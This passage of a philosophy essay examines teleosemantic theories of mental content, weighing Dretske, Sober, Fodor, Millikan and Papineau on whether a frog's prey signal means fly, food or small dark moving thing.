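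The altered haemoglobin can have some of these effects without the others. Suppose a rockfall blocks the way to the high pasture. An antelope with the altered haemoglobin still takes up more oxygen, but it eats no better than its neighbours. The haemoglobin is performing its function if that function is to take up oxygen, but not if it is to get the animal to better pasture. Most of us would probably say that the haemoglobin is fine and the rockfall is the problem. But the definition of a selected effect does not limit the function to taking up oxygen.

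The frog's detector also had a series of effects. By responding to small, dark, moving things, it helped the frog catch them, which fed the frog and so helped it survive and breed. The prey's appearance matters at the start of this series, and its nutritional value matters later. The difficulty of choosing one description of the detector's function therefore does not depend on Fodor's assumption, and would remain even if the pond had many inedible specks and plenty of pale food.

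### Near and distant causes

Dretske's 1986 example is a marine bacterium that needs oxygen-free surroundings. These bacteria contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which pull them towards magnetic north. In the northern hemisphere the Earth's field slopes downwards towards the north, so the magnets direct the bacteria down into low-oxygen sediment. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria follow it upwards and die. Dretske was looking for a case of error in nature that didn't depend on anyone's purposes, and this looks like one.

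When a bar magnet leads bacteria away from oxygen-free sediment, whether their magnetosomes are in error depends on what they have the function of indicating. If they are supposed to indicate oxygen-free sediment or the Earth's magnetic north, the magnet has caused a misrepresentation. But if they are supposed to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they are working properly and the bacteria have had bad luck. Past bacteria found the sediment by following the local field, so any selection for indicating the sediment was also selection for indicating the field.

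This is the distality problem, and it arises for people too. When you see a chair across the room, you represent a solid object at some distance, not the light it reflects or the firing of cells in your retina. If you represented either of those instead, you would not try to walk over and sit on the chair. Yet your visual system can respond to the chair only by responding to the light.

Giving an organism another way to detect the same thing does not obviously settle what its internal state has the function of indicating. Suppose the bacteria could also find the sediment by sensing that the light was growing dimmer. Their internal state might still have the function of indicating "local magnetic north or reduced light". Dretske responded by requiring that the organism be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the distant thing, so that no fixed list of nearer causes would exist. Whether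 this requirement solves the problem is controversial, and it seems to rule out misrepresentation by innate perceptual systems.

Choosing among the fly's properties doesn't solve the distality problem, which needs its own solution because light on a retina is not one of those properties. Even if we established that the frog's state is about something small, dark and moving, we would still have to explain why it is about a thing in the pond rather than a shadow on the retina.

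### Sober's sorting toy

The most common reply to Fodor uses Sober's 1984 distinction between selection of and selection for. Sober illustrated it with a child's toy, which Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, describes as a cylinder with three levels. Two layers with holes separate the levels, and the holes in the upper layer are larger. When a child shakes the toy, the small red balls inside end up at the bottom, the medium-sized blue balls in the middle and the large yellow balls at the top.

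All the balls at the bottom are both small and red, so there has been selection of small balls and selection of red balls. But they reached the bottom because they were small, and their colour had nothing to do with it. In Sober's terms, there has been selection for smallness only. A small green ball would also have reached the bottom, but a large red one would not.

The same test works on animals. A polar bear's thick coat is both warm and heavy. A warm coat would have spread even if it had been light, but a heavy coat would not have spread unless it was warm. So there was selection of heavy coats, but the selection was for warmth, not for weight. The earlier example of animals with silent hearts used the same kind of test.

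Many teleosemanticists have applied this reasoning to the frog. They argue that frogs would not have evolved a detector for small, dark, moving things if those things had been pellets, and that they would have evolved a detector for red triangles if flies had looked like red triangles. They conclude that responding to dark specks was just how frogs detected flies, and that the frog's state is about flies.

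Kim Sterelny reached that conclusion in 1990. Millikan and Lawrence Shapiro used the same kind of argument to conclude that the state is about food, because if flies had not been food, frogs would have evolved to detect something that was. The argument's supporters have reached different answers with it, which is a reason to look more closely at what it can establish.

### A thousand snaps

Suppose a frog's ancestors made 1,000 snaps, of which 900 caught flies, 80 caught other edible insects, and 20 caught inedible specks. Each meal added 10 units to their reproductive success, and each wasted snap subtracted 1 unit. These numbers are invented. In total, the snaps added 980 × 10 − 20 × 1 = 9,780 units. The table divides this total between correct and mistaken snaps on three readings of the frog's state.

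| What the state means | Correct snaps | Mistaken snaps | Total earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly is here | 900, earning 9,000 | 100, earning 780 | 9,780 |
| Food is here | 980, earning 9,800 | 20, losing 20 | 9,780 |
| Something small, dark and moving is here | 1,000, earning 9,780 | None | 9,780 |

The readings disagree about which snaps were mistakes, but the total is the same. Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, derives this result for an imaginary creature that grabs orange, round things, most of which are peaches. He defines the contribution that a detector makes to fitness, when we describe it as a detector of Fs, as

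FC(F) = P(F) × [P(on|F) × w(on|F) + P(off|F) × w(off|F)] + P(not F) × [P(on|not F) × w(on|not F) + P(off|not F) × w(off|not F)].

Here "on" means that the detector responds, and w is the average payoff for each kind of occasion. The formula adds up the payoffs from hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, weighted by how often each occurs. If we change F from "peach" to "orange, round thing", some occasions move from one category to another, but the sum stays the same.

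The equality follows from arithmetic and would hold for any class, including things that approached from the left. Martínez excludes irrelevant classes by also requiring that the detector respond more often when an F is present than it does in general, and that this not be due to chance. In the frog's pond, flies, food and small, dark, moving things could all satisfy that condition. Choosing the class that fits the most snaps would not help either, because it favours the trigger class, just as the most reliable cause of Joan's belief was "a cat or a small fox".

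Sober's test looks more promising because it involves ponds where the properties don't always occur together. We can change the ancestral pond in three ways while keeping the frogs the same.

| The pond | Snaps | Meals | Total earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it was | 1,000 | 980 | 9,780 |
| Flies contain no nutrients | 1,000 | 80 | −120 |
| Equally nutritious lookalikes replace the flies | 1,000 | 980 | 9,780 |
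| All the prey is large and pale | 20 | 0 | −20 |

If flies had contained no nutrients, the frogs would have wasted 920 snaps and lost more than they gained, although flies were as common as ever. Snapping would have benefited the frogs just as much if equally nutritious lookalikes had replaced the flies. Like the redness of the balls, being a fly therefore made no difference of its own once we hold the prey's appearance and nutritional value fixed.

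The prey's appearance also mattered, because if all the prey had been large and pale, the frogs would have ignored it and snapped only at the 20 specks. Snapping would have stopped helping the frogs if the prey had not been nutritious or had looked different, so Sober's test eliminates "fly" but leaves both "food" and "small, dark, moving thing". To choose between these, Millikan looks at what the user of the signal needs and Neander at what the visual system can detect, and neither consideration comes from the test. "Fly" may still be a candidate, because Martínez argues that content involves the kind of thing that explains why the other properties went together.

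### Changing the frog as well as the pond

Someone who thinks the function is to detect food might object that when we imagine different prey, we should let the frogs evolve too. If the prey had been large and pale, frogs would have evolved to detect large, pale things, so the function is to detect food, whatever it looks like.

Artiga replies that the argument about the frog no longer uses Sober's test. When we ask whether a small green ball would have reached the bottom, we keep the toy, the shaking and the result in question the same. The frog argument changes the prey and then changes the frog's visual system to match. If we leave the visual system unchanged, the frogs probably die out, and they would also have died out if the prey had kept its appearance and lost its nutrients. Sober's test distinguishes properties that caused a result from those that did not, so it cannot help us choose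 between two properties that were both causes.

Artiga also counts being a fly as one of the causes. The pond of lookalikes suggests that he is wrong about that, but his point holds for being food and for appearance.

He also doubts that anyone will find an independent justification for the modified argument, because it would make the content of the frog's state depend on irrelevant facts. Suppose flies nourish frogs because they contain certain proteins. On the modified argument, whether the frog's state is about flies or about these proteins depends on what frogs would have done if flies had lacked them. Frogs might have switched to other animals that contained the same proteins. But if those animals had been poisonous or too fast to catch, it might have been easier for frogs to keep eating flies and adapt to whatever proteins flies did contain.

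According to the argument, the state would be about proteins if switching were easy and about flies if it were not. It is hard to believe that what a frog represents today depends on the speed of some animal no frog has ever hunted. Artiga concludes that teleosemanticists should give up this argument and still need an answer to the indeterminacy problem.

### Do the descriptions compete?

Goode and Griffiths had already criticised the argument in 1995 for a different reason: they thought it led to an absurd result. If flies had not increased the frogs' fitness, frogs would not have been selected to catch them, and would have evolved to catch whatever did increase their fitness. By the same reasoning that gave us "fly" or "food", the frog's state must mean that a fitness-enhancing thing is here. Artiga adds that every representation natural selection has produced would have this content, so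 a frog's signal about prey would mean the same as a rabbit's signal about a hawk.

Goode and Griffiths thought it was a mistake to treat descriptions at different levels as rivals. If a version of Sober's toy used a light sensor to let only red balls through to the bottom, it would select for colour, as opposed to size, and also for redness. Both descriptions would be true, because selecting for redness is a way of selecting for colour. In the same way, they held, the polar bear's coat spread because it was warm and because it increased fitness, and the second explanation supplements the first. On this view, we can use Sober's distinction to separate warmth from weight, which are at the same level, but not to choose between warmth and fitness.

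In Goode and Griffiths's example, a population geneticist might say that a frog's detector is for finding fitness-enhancing things, an ecologist that it is for finding flies, and a neuroanatomist that it is for finding moving black dots. Goode and Griffiths accepted that function is indeterminate in this sense, but called the indeterminacy "harmless" because each description serves a different kind of explanation.

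One of Artiga's two objections is that this makes what the frog represents depend on an observer's purposes, which a naturalistic theory cannot allow. Goode and Griffiths might answer that all the descriptions are true regardless of our purposes, which determine only which ones we mention. But that answer would leave open whether the frog is wrong when it snaps at an inedible speck. The snap would be a mistake on the ecologist's description and correct on the neuroanatomist's, and a theory of misrepresentation ought to determine which it is.

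His other objection is that the properties in question are not at different levels in the required sense. A ball cannot be red without being coloured, so we cannot describe the situation that Sober's test would need. But a coat can be warm without increasing fitness, and a fly can fail to be food. Since one property can be present without the other, we can ask what would have happened in that case.

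This may interpret "level" too strictly. A coat could increase fitness in the Arctic by being warm, even though warmth would not increase fitness in the tropics, and we would still not have to choose between the two explanations. Goode and Griffiths therefore seem to have a point about fitness. It is less clear that they have one about food and appearance, because being small and dark is not a way of being nutritious, and the two properties play different roles in the same meal.

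### Can selection distinguish coextensive traits at all?

In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor later extended his criticism of teleosemantics to explanations by natural selection in general. He starts from a logical difference between "selection" and "selection for". If selection favours elephants, and elephants live in Africa, then selection favours things that live in Africa. But it does not follow that selection favours elephants for living in Africa. It may have favoured them for their big ears, even if all and only the animals with big ears lived in Africa.

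Philosophers call a context intensional, with an "s", if replacing an expression in it with another that applies to the same things can make a true statement false. "Selection for" creates such a context, unlike plain "selection".

Something must therefore make it true that selection favoured one of two coextensive traits and not the other. Fodor thinks this depends on what would have happened if one had occurred without the other, and he can find only two things that might determine the answer.

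One way to settle which of two correlated traits is being selected for is to appeal to the intentions of whoever is selecting. Suppose Granny breeds zinnias to sell at market, and the zinnias that sell best also have elaborate roots. She is selecting for market value and not for roots, because she wants money and may know nothing about roots. But natural selection has no mind, and talk of what "Mother Nature" prefers is only a metaphor, so intentions can't settle which trait it selects for.

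The other is a law that one trait always beats another, which would cover even cases that have never occurred. Fodor thinks there are no such laws, because whether a trait is useful depends so heavily on circumstances. Being green may help an animal by hiding it on a green background, but not if it also prevents mates from finding it. Some animals benefit from being large and others from being small. He concludes that natural selection cannot explain how traits are distributed among living things.

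Sober's toy looks like a counterexample because it selects for size without having a mind or obeying any law of selection. In a note on a similar sorting device, Fodor grants that the mechanism's structure determines what would have got through. But he replies that this is a matter of mechanics, and that the device would sort a single marble the same way, whereas Darwinian selection involves competition.

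This seems to concede what his opponents need. Hearts and frogs' stomachs are mechanisms too, and how they work determines what would have happened to animals with silent hearts or to frogs in a pond of lookalikes. Competition explains how such differences affect the number of descendants, but it need not also distinguish pumping from noise. Fodor also allows that we can explain afterwards why one population did better than another, and denies only that these explanations rest on general laws about traits. The selected-effects theory does not obviously require such laws. Artiga likewise accepts reasoning about situations that never arose, since Sober's test already relies on it, and objects only to the particular situations used in the argument about the frog.

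Fodor also charges teleosemantics with circularity, because "selected for" is already the sort of notion that a theory of intentionality is supposed to explain. But intensionality is a property of sentences, and many intensional sentences have nothing to do with minds. For example, "because" is intensional in "the bridge collapsed because the lorry was heavy". That sentence can be true while "the bridge collapsed because the lorry was red" is false, even if all and only the heavy lorries are red.

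His general argument therefore seems to fail, at least against theories that define selection for a property in terms of what caused what. The problem about the frog remains, because the prey's appearance and its nutritional value were both causes.

### Content that depends on a description

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin draw on Fodor for their own objection, which Mann and Pain (2021) set out and reply to in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*. Hutto and Myin accept that selection can give an animal's internal states the function of guiding its responses to particular things, and that these states can fail to do this. But they argue that this does not amount to content, because a state with content presents a thing under a certain description. They add that an explanation by natural selection stays true however we describe the thing, so biology cannot determine which description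 belongs to the state. They conclude that the simplest minds are directed at things without representing them, and that content depends on social practices.

Mann and Pain think this combines two separate demands: that a state with content should be able to be true or false, and that it should represent its object under a particular description. They argue that teleosemantics meets the first demand and does not have to meet the second.

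For truth, they rely on Millikan's version of the theory, in which a signal is true when it corresponds to the world as it is supposed to, given how the systems that send and receive it became adapted to each other. If a shadow sets off the frog's signal, this correspondence is missing and the signal is false.

John Haugeland had doubted that functions could provide even this much. He imagined a species of insect-eating bird that avoids yellow butterflies, because most of the poisonous ones are yellow. A certain pattern of red and green stripes triggers the same avoidance, although butterflies with those stripes are generally edible. Haugeland argued that we cannot say the birds mistake the stripes for yellow, because every normal bird of the species responds to the stripes, and only the mechanism's normal working could make yellow its target.

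Mann and Pain answer that Haugeland has not ruled out a more elaborate account based on functions, including functions that come from learning. The selection history also suggests that the bird is wrong about poison when it refuses a striped butterfly, since it loses a meal and the avoidance did not spread because it made birds lose meals. But this does not show that the bird is wrong about colour.

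The demand about descriptions comes from a puzzle that goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege. In Mann and Pain's version, Fred is only mildly interested when he reads in the paper that Mark Twain has died. Later the grocer tells him that Sam Clemens, a popular local figure, has died, and Fred is upset. He does not know that Twain and Clemens were the same man. If the content of a belief is just its truth condition, Fred learned the same thing twice, and his different reactions are hard to explain. Frege's followers answer that the two beliefs present the man in different ways, and that the way a belief presents him is part of its content.

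Mann and Pain reply that Fred can have two beliefs with the same content. He has two mental items, which Millikan calls unicepts, that stand for the same man. One is connected with the name "Twain" and the novels, and the other with "Clemens" and the neighbour Fred meets in the street. The grocer's news activates the neighbour unicept, so Fred connects the death with someone he knows. The difference is in how his beliefs are connected, so a second kind of content is unnecessary. Teleosemanticists need not accept unicepts, since other accounts of the puzzle are also compatible with their theory.

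This is a good answer to the claim that all content must involve a description, but it does not solve the problem about the frog. Fred's beliefs are true in exactly the same circumstances whether they involve "Twain" or "Clemens", because both names refer to one man. But "food" and "small, dark, moving thing" name different properties. An inedible speck can be small, dark and moving without being food, so the choice between the two descriptions affects when the frog's signal is true.

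## Is content fixed by what the user of a signal needs?

Ruth Millikan's theory, often called biosemantics, distinguishes the producer of a signal from its consumer. In the frog, the visual system is the producer, and the motor mechanisms that respond to the signal by darting out the tongue are the consumer. The signal's content depends mainly on what the world has to be like for the consumer to do its job.

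### Millikan's procedure

The producer and consumer of a signal may be two animals or two parts of one animal, but natural selection or learning must have fitted them to work together. Given such a pair, we can find what a signal means in four steps.

1. Find the consumer, the system that acts on the signal.
2. Find the effect for which selection favoured that consumer.
3. Look at the past occasions when the consumer had this effect, and ask what conditions explain its success.
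4. Find the rule that paired signals with those conditions. A signal's content is the condition that the rule assigns to it.

Millikan calls the explanation in step 3 a Normal explanation, and the conditions it mentions Normal conditions. "Normal" is capitalized as a technical term because these conditions need not be common. They also need not include everything that made a difference at the time. According to Artiga in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, content depends on the least detailed explanation that is sufficient. To explain how hearts have circulated blood, we have to mention a supply of oxygen, a closed circuit of vessels and regular electrical impulses. A complete explanation would also mention where the impulses came from and that gravity stayed constant, but we can leave those details out.

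Beavers slap the water with their tails when danger approaches, and other beavers dive for cover. The consumer of the signal is the mechanism that makes these other beavers dive. Selection favoured this mechanism because diving got beavers away from danger, whereas diving when there was no danger only wasted energy. So danger is the condition that explains the mechanism's past successes. The time and place of a splash count as part of the signal because the time and place of the danger vary with them, so a splash at place l and time t means danger at l and t.

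Honeybees have a richer system. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and other bees fly off to look for the nectar. The direction and length of one part of the dance, the waggle run, vary with the direction and distance of the nectar. Past flights succeeded when there was nectar at the matching location, so the rule pairs each combination of direction and length with a location. The rule also covers new dances, because selection favoured the system of dances as a whole. If each second of waggling stands for a kilometre, a run of 1.37 seconds means nectar 1.37 kilometres away, even if no earlier run lasted exactly that long.

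Selection favoured the frog's prey-catching system because it supplied frogs with food. Ancestral snaps caught food when there was food where the tongue went. The signal therefore means that there is frog food here now, and frog food is the reward-relevant class.

Sober's test could not separate "food" from "small, dark, moving thing", because ancestral frogs needed their prey to look right as well as to nourish them. But the prey had to look right only so that the producer would send the signal. Suppose the signal has already occurred, and ask what else the consumer needed. If the prey had been pale, the tongue would have brought in the same meal. If the prey had contained no nutrients, the snap would have been wasted. So once we start from the consumer, the prey's colour drops out and its food value stays. (Size matters to the consumer too, since a frog can't swallow a heron, but a heron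 isn't frog food anyway.)

The same reasoning deals with the distality problem, at least for the frog. The frog detects a fly partly by the light it reflects, but neither that light nor the image on the retina feeds the frog. Millikan can give this answer even for an innate detector, because she does not require, as Dretske does, that the animal be able to learn new ways of finding its prey.

On Millikan's view, simple signals also have directive content, which is the effect they are supposed to have on the consumer. When a hen finds food, she makes a characteristic sound that brings her chicks to it. The sound means both that there is food at that place and that the chicks should go there and eat. Artiga objects that every representation would then be partly an instruction, because every representation has a consumer that is supposed to do something in response. The rest of this section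 is about descriptive content, where the problem about the frog arises.

Stegmann (2009) concludes in *A Consumer‐Based Teleosemantics for Animal Signals* that Millikan's theory fails to account for the content of animal signals, because many of them lack the cooperation it requires. Predatory fireflies are a possible example. Females of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of *Photinus* females and eat the males that come. We would like to call such a flash false, but Withrington notes in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* that philosophers disagree about whether Millikan can do so, since predator and prey have no history of cooperating.

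### Signals that are usually false

A signal can have a content that is seldom true, because Normal conditions can be rare. Sperm are the standard illustration. Nearly all sperm die without meeting an egg, but their function is still to fertilise one, because sperm exist now as a result of the few that did.

In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) applies this to the alarm calls of vervet monkeys in Kenya. The monkeys have separate calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Ethologists found that they respond to a leopard call by running up into trees, to an eagle call by looking up and to a snake call by looking down. Papineau supposes, for the sake of argument, that clouds and aeroplanes cause the vast majority of eagle calls. A cautious monkey might well call at the slightest sign of an eagle, because a needless glance upwards does little harm and missing an eagle can be fatal.

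Suppose that looking up lowers a monkey's fitness by 1 unit, but prevents a loss of 500 units when there is an eagle. Of 1,000 calls, 20 are responses to eagles and the rest are false alarms. By looking up every time, the monkeys gain 20 × 500 − 1,000 × 1 = 9,000 units. They would gain something as long as more than one call in 500 was true. If none of the calls had been responses to eagles, they would have lost 1,000 units. The benefit therefore depends on the eagles, so the call means that there is an eagle, however often a cloud sets it off.

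A theory that identified the call's content with its most reliable cause would have to include the clouds, as the crude causal theory had to include Joan's fox. On Millikan's theory, the signals only had to coincide with eagles often enough for the response to be beneficial overall.

True signals do not always succeed and false ones do not always fail, though we might expect them to if content depends on success. Papineau describes a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream, believing that there is water in it. The stream is dry, but the monkey comes across a pool on the way and gets its drink, even though its belief was false. Papineau answers that the belief's job was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream. It did not do that, and the monkey got its drink by luck. Similarly, an insect's camouflage might delight a child whose laughter scares off a bird, but the camouflage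 would not then be doing what it is for.

Some beliefs may be useful because they are false. Suppose that most people overrate their social standing, and that selection favoured this because it makes them more enterprising. Applied to that benefit, Millikan's procedure would make the belief "I have high standing" mean that one has low standing, since that is when the inflated view helps. Papineau replies that such a belief has two functions, as earlobes may serve both hearing and the control of body temperature. On his view, content depends on the function of guiding action towards whatever the person wants at the time. Someone who enters a popularity contest to win $100, for example, needs the belief to be true. This reply is reasonable, but it means that to work out a state's content from the effects for which selection favoured it, we must already know which of them belong to its function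 of guiding action.

### Oxygen, infected flies and hungry leopards

A frog's snap would not have fed it without oxygen in the air, so oxygen also helps to explain the ancestral successes. But nobody wants to say that the frog's signal means "there is food here and the air contains enough oxygen". Keeping to the least detailed Normal explanation may not be enough to leave oxygen out, because Artiga's own short explanation of the heart includes an oxygen supply.

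The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a better answer from Nicholas Shea and others. Only conditions specific to a signal count towards its content. A condition is not specific if it is also needed, or normally holds, when the signal is absent. Frogs need oxygen and gravity whether or not they are looking at a fly, so neither is part of the content. Food within reach of the tongue can be, because it matters for snapping and is usually absent when the signal is.

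A harder objection to answer is that some conditions would make the content too specific. An infected fly or a nearby crow might kill the frog. The snaps that explain why frogs have this system were at healthy flies with no crow nearby. Neander therefore argued that on Millikan's theory the signal means something like "food that is not infected, with no crow nearby". The requirement of specificity probably rules out the condition about crows, since crows are absent most of the time anyway. It does not rule out the condition about infection, because "healthy food within reach" is as specific to the signal as "food within reach".

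Neander's other example is the male hoverfly, which chases things that look like female hoverflies. Millikan took the male's internal signal to mean that a female is present. But only females that were fertile and lived long enough to reproduce could have helped spread the trait, so by the same reasoning the signal should be about fertile females that are not about to be eaten.

Millikan replied that the frog's signal could have the more specific content only if the visual system, which produces the signal, had the function of making signals that matched uninfected food. That would require the system to be sensitive to some sign of infection in the light reaching the eye, and there is no such sign. Many passages in Millikan's earlier writings suggest that content depends on the consumer alone. She rejects that reading, but her reply gives the producer a larger role than those passages suggest.

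Withrington thinks the reply fails, because what Millikan means by sensitivity is only correlation, and the signal also correlates with healthy prey. Suppose we watch a frog at 1,000 moments. A fly is in range at 100 of them and a drifting pellet at 10 others, and the detector fires at all 110 and at no other time. Five of the flies are infected, so a healthy fly is in range 9.5 per cent of the time overall. When the detector fires, a healthy fly is in range about 86 per cent of the time (95 out of 110), and a fly of any kind about 91 per cent of the time. It is hard to see why only the correlation with flies of any kind should contribute to the signal's content.

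A defender of Millikan could ask for more than correlation and count "not infected" as part of the content only if the visual system can tell healthy flies from infected ones. It can't, since it fires at both. But it also fires at both flies and pellets, so the same requirement rules out "food" and leaves something like "small, dark and moving". This seems to me the most serious difficulty for the procedure, because the obvious repair gives up the "food" verdict that made the procedure attractive.

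Withrington finds the same problem in animal communication. A leopard that has just eaten and has no cubs to feed is no threat to a vervet. Running up a tree helped the monkeys only when the leopard was ready to hunt, so the leopard call should mean "carnivore that is hungry or has cubs to feed", but ethologists do not describe it that way. The beaver's splash looks like an easier case only because "danger" is vague enough to cover whether the predator is hungry. Once we make "danger" precise, a splash at the sight of a well-fed predator should count as false.

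Common marmosets, which are small South American monkeys, present a similar case. They give a particular call when they see insects but not when they see fruit. The researchers who studied the call say that it signals insect food, and they note that insects are an important source of protein. Millikan first described the frog's prey as "edible bug" and later as "frog food". Withrington argues that the same reasoning should take her from "insects" to "protein-rich objects". He thinks that a theory of content ought to explain the descriptions ethologists rely on, not correct them. One could reply that ethologists choose their labels for convenience and are not trying to distinguish what the call means from why it is useful. Still, if agreeing with ethologists about vervets and eagles counts in favor of Millikan's theory, disagreeing with them about vervets and hungry leopards should count against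 it.

### The kimus

Paul Pietroski's 1992 objection is about imaginary creatures called kimus. They are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. These kimus enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the rising sun or some red flowers. Predators called snorfs hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mechanism spreads only because the climbers escape them.

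Pietroski thinks it is obvious that B means that something red is there, and that the kimus climb because they want to see red. Under Millikan's procedure, B instead means that the place is free of snorfs, and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red, because going towards red things helped the kimus only when it took them away from snorfs. Yet if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorfs, the kimus would eagerly join them. A living kimu may never have seen a snorf, and might not recognise one in front of it.

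Millikan accepts the verdict. She distinguishes the properties that a state represents from those that cause it, and asks how else a tortoise could think that there is chow over there. Nutritiousness is invisible, so it can't cause the tortoise's perceptual state. The example shows that a theory which lets animals represent only what causes their perceptions will have trouble with hidden properties, but not that the kimus represent one. If a tortoise lost interest in things that turned out to be inedible, we would have some evidence, apart from its ancestry, that it was after food. Pietroski's story includes no similar evidence that a kimu is trying to avoid snorfs.

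Carolyn Price, whose own theory resembles Millikan's, defends the verdict by arguing that it makes better sense of what kimus do. She thinks that we ascribe beliefs and desires to show that an animal's behaviour is reasonable, and that avoiding snorfs is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two replies. First, wanting to see red may be reason enough, just as some people get up early to see a sunrise. Second, the sciences of the mind may ascribe content to explain what an animal is able to do, rather than to make its behaviour look reasonable. Price's reading also has trouble explaining the flag case, because it requires a kimu to walk in among the snorfs because it believes there are none there. The desire to see red explains the kimu's behaviour with both the hill and the flag.

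Papineau replies that Pietroski's readers are imagining more than the story contains. They picture creatures with general-purpose vision, which could use the sight of red to find apples or avoid blood as well as to climb hills. Papineau allows that B might well represent red in such creatures, since it would serve many ends. But if B never does anything except get kimus away from snorfs, he sees nothing odd in saying that it represents the absence of snorfs. This is the best of the replies, and it makes clear how the creatures would have to differ for B to represent red. It is less clear whether the reply fits Pietroski's kimus, because they enjoy the sight of red and go looking for it, which sounds more like wanting something than like a reflex.

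Spix's disc-winged bats are a similar case among real animals. They roost inside rolled-up leaves, and a bat in a suitable leaf calls to guide its group there. One benefit of a roost is protection from predators. Withrington argues that if a theory says kimus represent snorf-free places, it should also say that the bats' call means, at least in part, a place that is safe from predators. Ethologists, however, say that the call conveys the location of the roost. The parallel is not exact, because a roost presumably does more for a bat than hide it. Withrington would add the requirement that a signal can represent only something that helps cause the sender to produce it. On Neander's theory, which relies on what a perceptual system can respond to, B means red.

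### Starting from desires

Millikan's procedure is easiest to use when a signal has one consumer with one job, but a human belief can serve many purposes. The belief that there is food in the fridge can help someone get lunch, clean the fridge, or hide the food from a flatmate. David Papineau, who published an early version of teleosemantics in the same year as Millikan's book, deals with this by starting from desires.

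On his theory, a desire's content is the effect that selection favoured it for producing. This selection was either natural selection among our ancestors or learning, in which a reward followed when the desire led to that effect. A belief's content is the condition that guarantees that acting on the belief will satisfy the desire it is combined with. Suppose that you want food and a certain belief leads you to go to the fridge. Your desire will be satisfied if there is food in the fridge, so the belief's content is that there is food in the fridge.

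No one acts on a single belief. You also need to be right about where the fridge is and whether you can open it. Papineau therefore applies the rule to whole sets of beliefs, and works out what one belief contributes by comparing the different sets that include it. But success also depends on things like gravity, about which you may have no beliefs at all, so true beliefs do not strictly guarantee success. This is the oxygen problem again, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear how Papineau should change the theory to deal with it.

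Desires raise their own difficulties. Nobody before John has wanted to bury a broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, so selection could not have favoured his desire to do so for its past effects. People have wanted to end their own lives before, but satisfying that desire never made anyone fitter or brought a reward that could strengthen it. And a desire for sunny weather, or to change the past, cannot help bring about its own satisfaction.

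Papineau could reply that these desires get their contents from the concepts that make them up. Selection gives some basic beliefs and desires their contents, the concepts in them get contents from their role there, and people can then combine the concepts in new ways. He says much the same about beliefs. He doubts that anyone had thought that old tables make good toothpicks before he wrote it down, but that thought can still have a content, just as a bee's dance can mean a location that no bee has danced before. This seems the right kind of answer, though he would still have to explain how a concept gets its content from the desires it occurs in. It also limits the theory, because the claim that a desire's content is the effect selection favoured it for would apply only to basic desires.

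A basic desire also has too many effects. The desire for food causes bodily movements, which lead to eating, which leads to the uptake of nutrients, which helps the eater survive and have children. Selection favoured the desire because of all these effects, just as it favoured the antelopes' haemoglobin because of a series of effects. We therefore have no reason yet to call it a desire for food rather than a desire for nutrients in the blood or for descendants.

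To stop this, Papineau borrows the idea of a specific function from Neander. Biologists explain a body by dividing it into systems and then dividing those systems into parts. A part's specific function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have at the level where it first appears as a part. When we divide the circulatory system, the heart appears as the part that pumps blood. Hearts are also for getting oxygen round the body, but they share that job with the lungs. If the lungs fail, oxygen does not circulate, but the heart has still done its own job. Similarly, your desire for water has done its job once you have drunk some, even if your stomach is not working and the water does you no good.

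This deals fairly well with the later effects but less well with the earlier ones, since the most immediate effect of wanting water is presumably to move your arms and legs. Papineau might say that the movements differ from one occasion to the next, while getting water is common to them. But then this common result picks out the content, and the rule about the most immediate effect does not do so by itself.

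### The frog again

Papineau long thought that only creatures with beliefs and desires had states with fully determinate contents, but he changed his mind in the 2016 paper. In 2003 he had argued that the frog's state was indeterminate because it could equally well belong to a system for catching prey, one for getting prey into the stomach or one for digesting it.

Papineau's new theory covers signals of all kinds. Suppose a consumer whose function is to achieve some end E responds to a signal R with behaviour B. R then represents C, the condition that ensures B will lead to E. For the vervets' calls, Papineau takes E to be survival and reproduction. When a creature has desires, E is whatever the desire is for, so the theory that starts from desires becomes a special case. The new theory also applies to perceptual systems. If one part of the visual system detects edges and another uses its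 output to build a representation of a whole object, E is the building of that representation, and survival is not directly involved.

Frogs do not seem to have desires, so Papineau looks for the specific function of the system that uses the signal. The prey-catching system turns the frog's head and sends out its tongue. It is supposed to catch insects so that the frog can swallow and digest them, but it has not failed if the frog can't swallow, so its specific function is catching. Papineau assigns the signal to this system and not to the larger ones because we can divide getting prey into the stomach into catching and swallowing without mentioning any signal. We need to mention the signal only when we explain how the catching works. He concludes that the signal means there is a flying insect in a certain direction.

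Millikan's answer was "frog food", so two consumer-based theories disagree about the standard example. Papineau's argument gives a reason to say that the system is for catching things rather than swallowing or digesting them, but not that it is for catching flying insects rather than food. Catching and digesting are successive effects, while being an insect and being food are properties of the thing caught, so settling one choice need not settle the other.

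Papineau's reason for excluding the trigger class is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his view. He says that a frog gains nothing by catching a speck of dirt that contains no nutrients. That is true, but the lack of nutrients makes no difference until the speck reaches the gut, and he has just said that what happens there is not part of the prey-catching system's function. Judged only by what that system does, a frog that catches a speck seems to have done as well as one that catches a fly. The kimus raise the same problem. B's most immediate effect is to get a kimu to something red, and the mechanism would hardly have malfunctioned if there were snorfs there. Specific functions would then give B the content that Pietroski wanted, though Papineau says that his theory gives "snorf-free".

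Neander's 1995 paper, from which Papineau took the idea, concluded that the frog's state represents a small, dark thing. Papineau blames this conclusion on her assumption that a healthy animal's traits cannot malfunction merely because its surroundings are unhelpful, which implies that a healthy frog makes no mistake when a speck of mud flies past. He has a point, because a sperm that never meets an egg has failed to do what it is for, even though nothing is wrong with it. But this shows only that a healthy frog could be mistaken about the speck, and whether it is mistaken still depends on what its prey-catching system is for catching.

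## Is content fixed by what a mechanism can detect?

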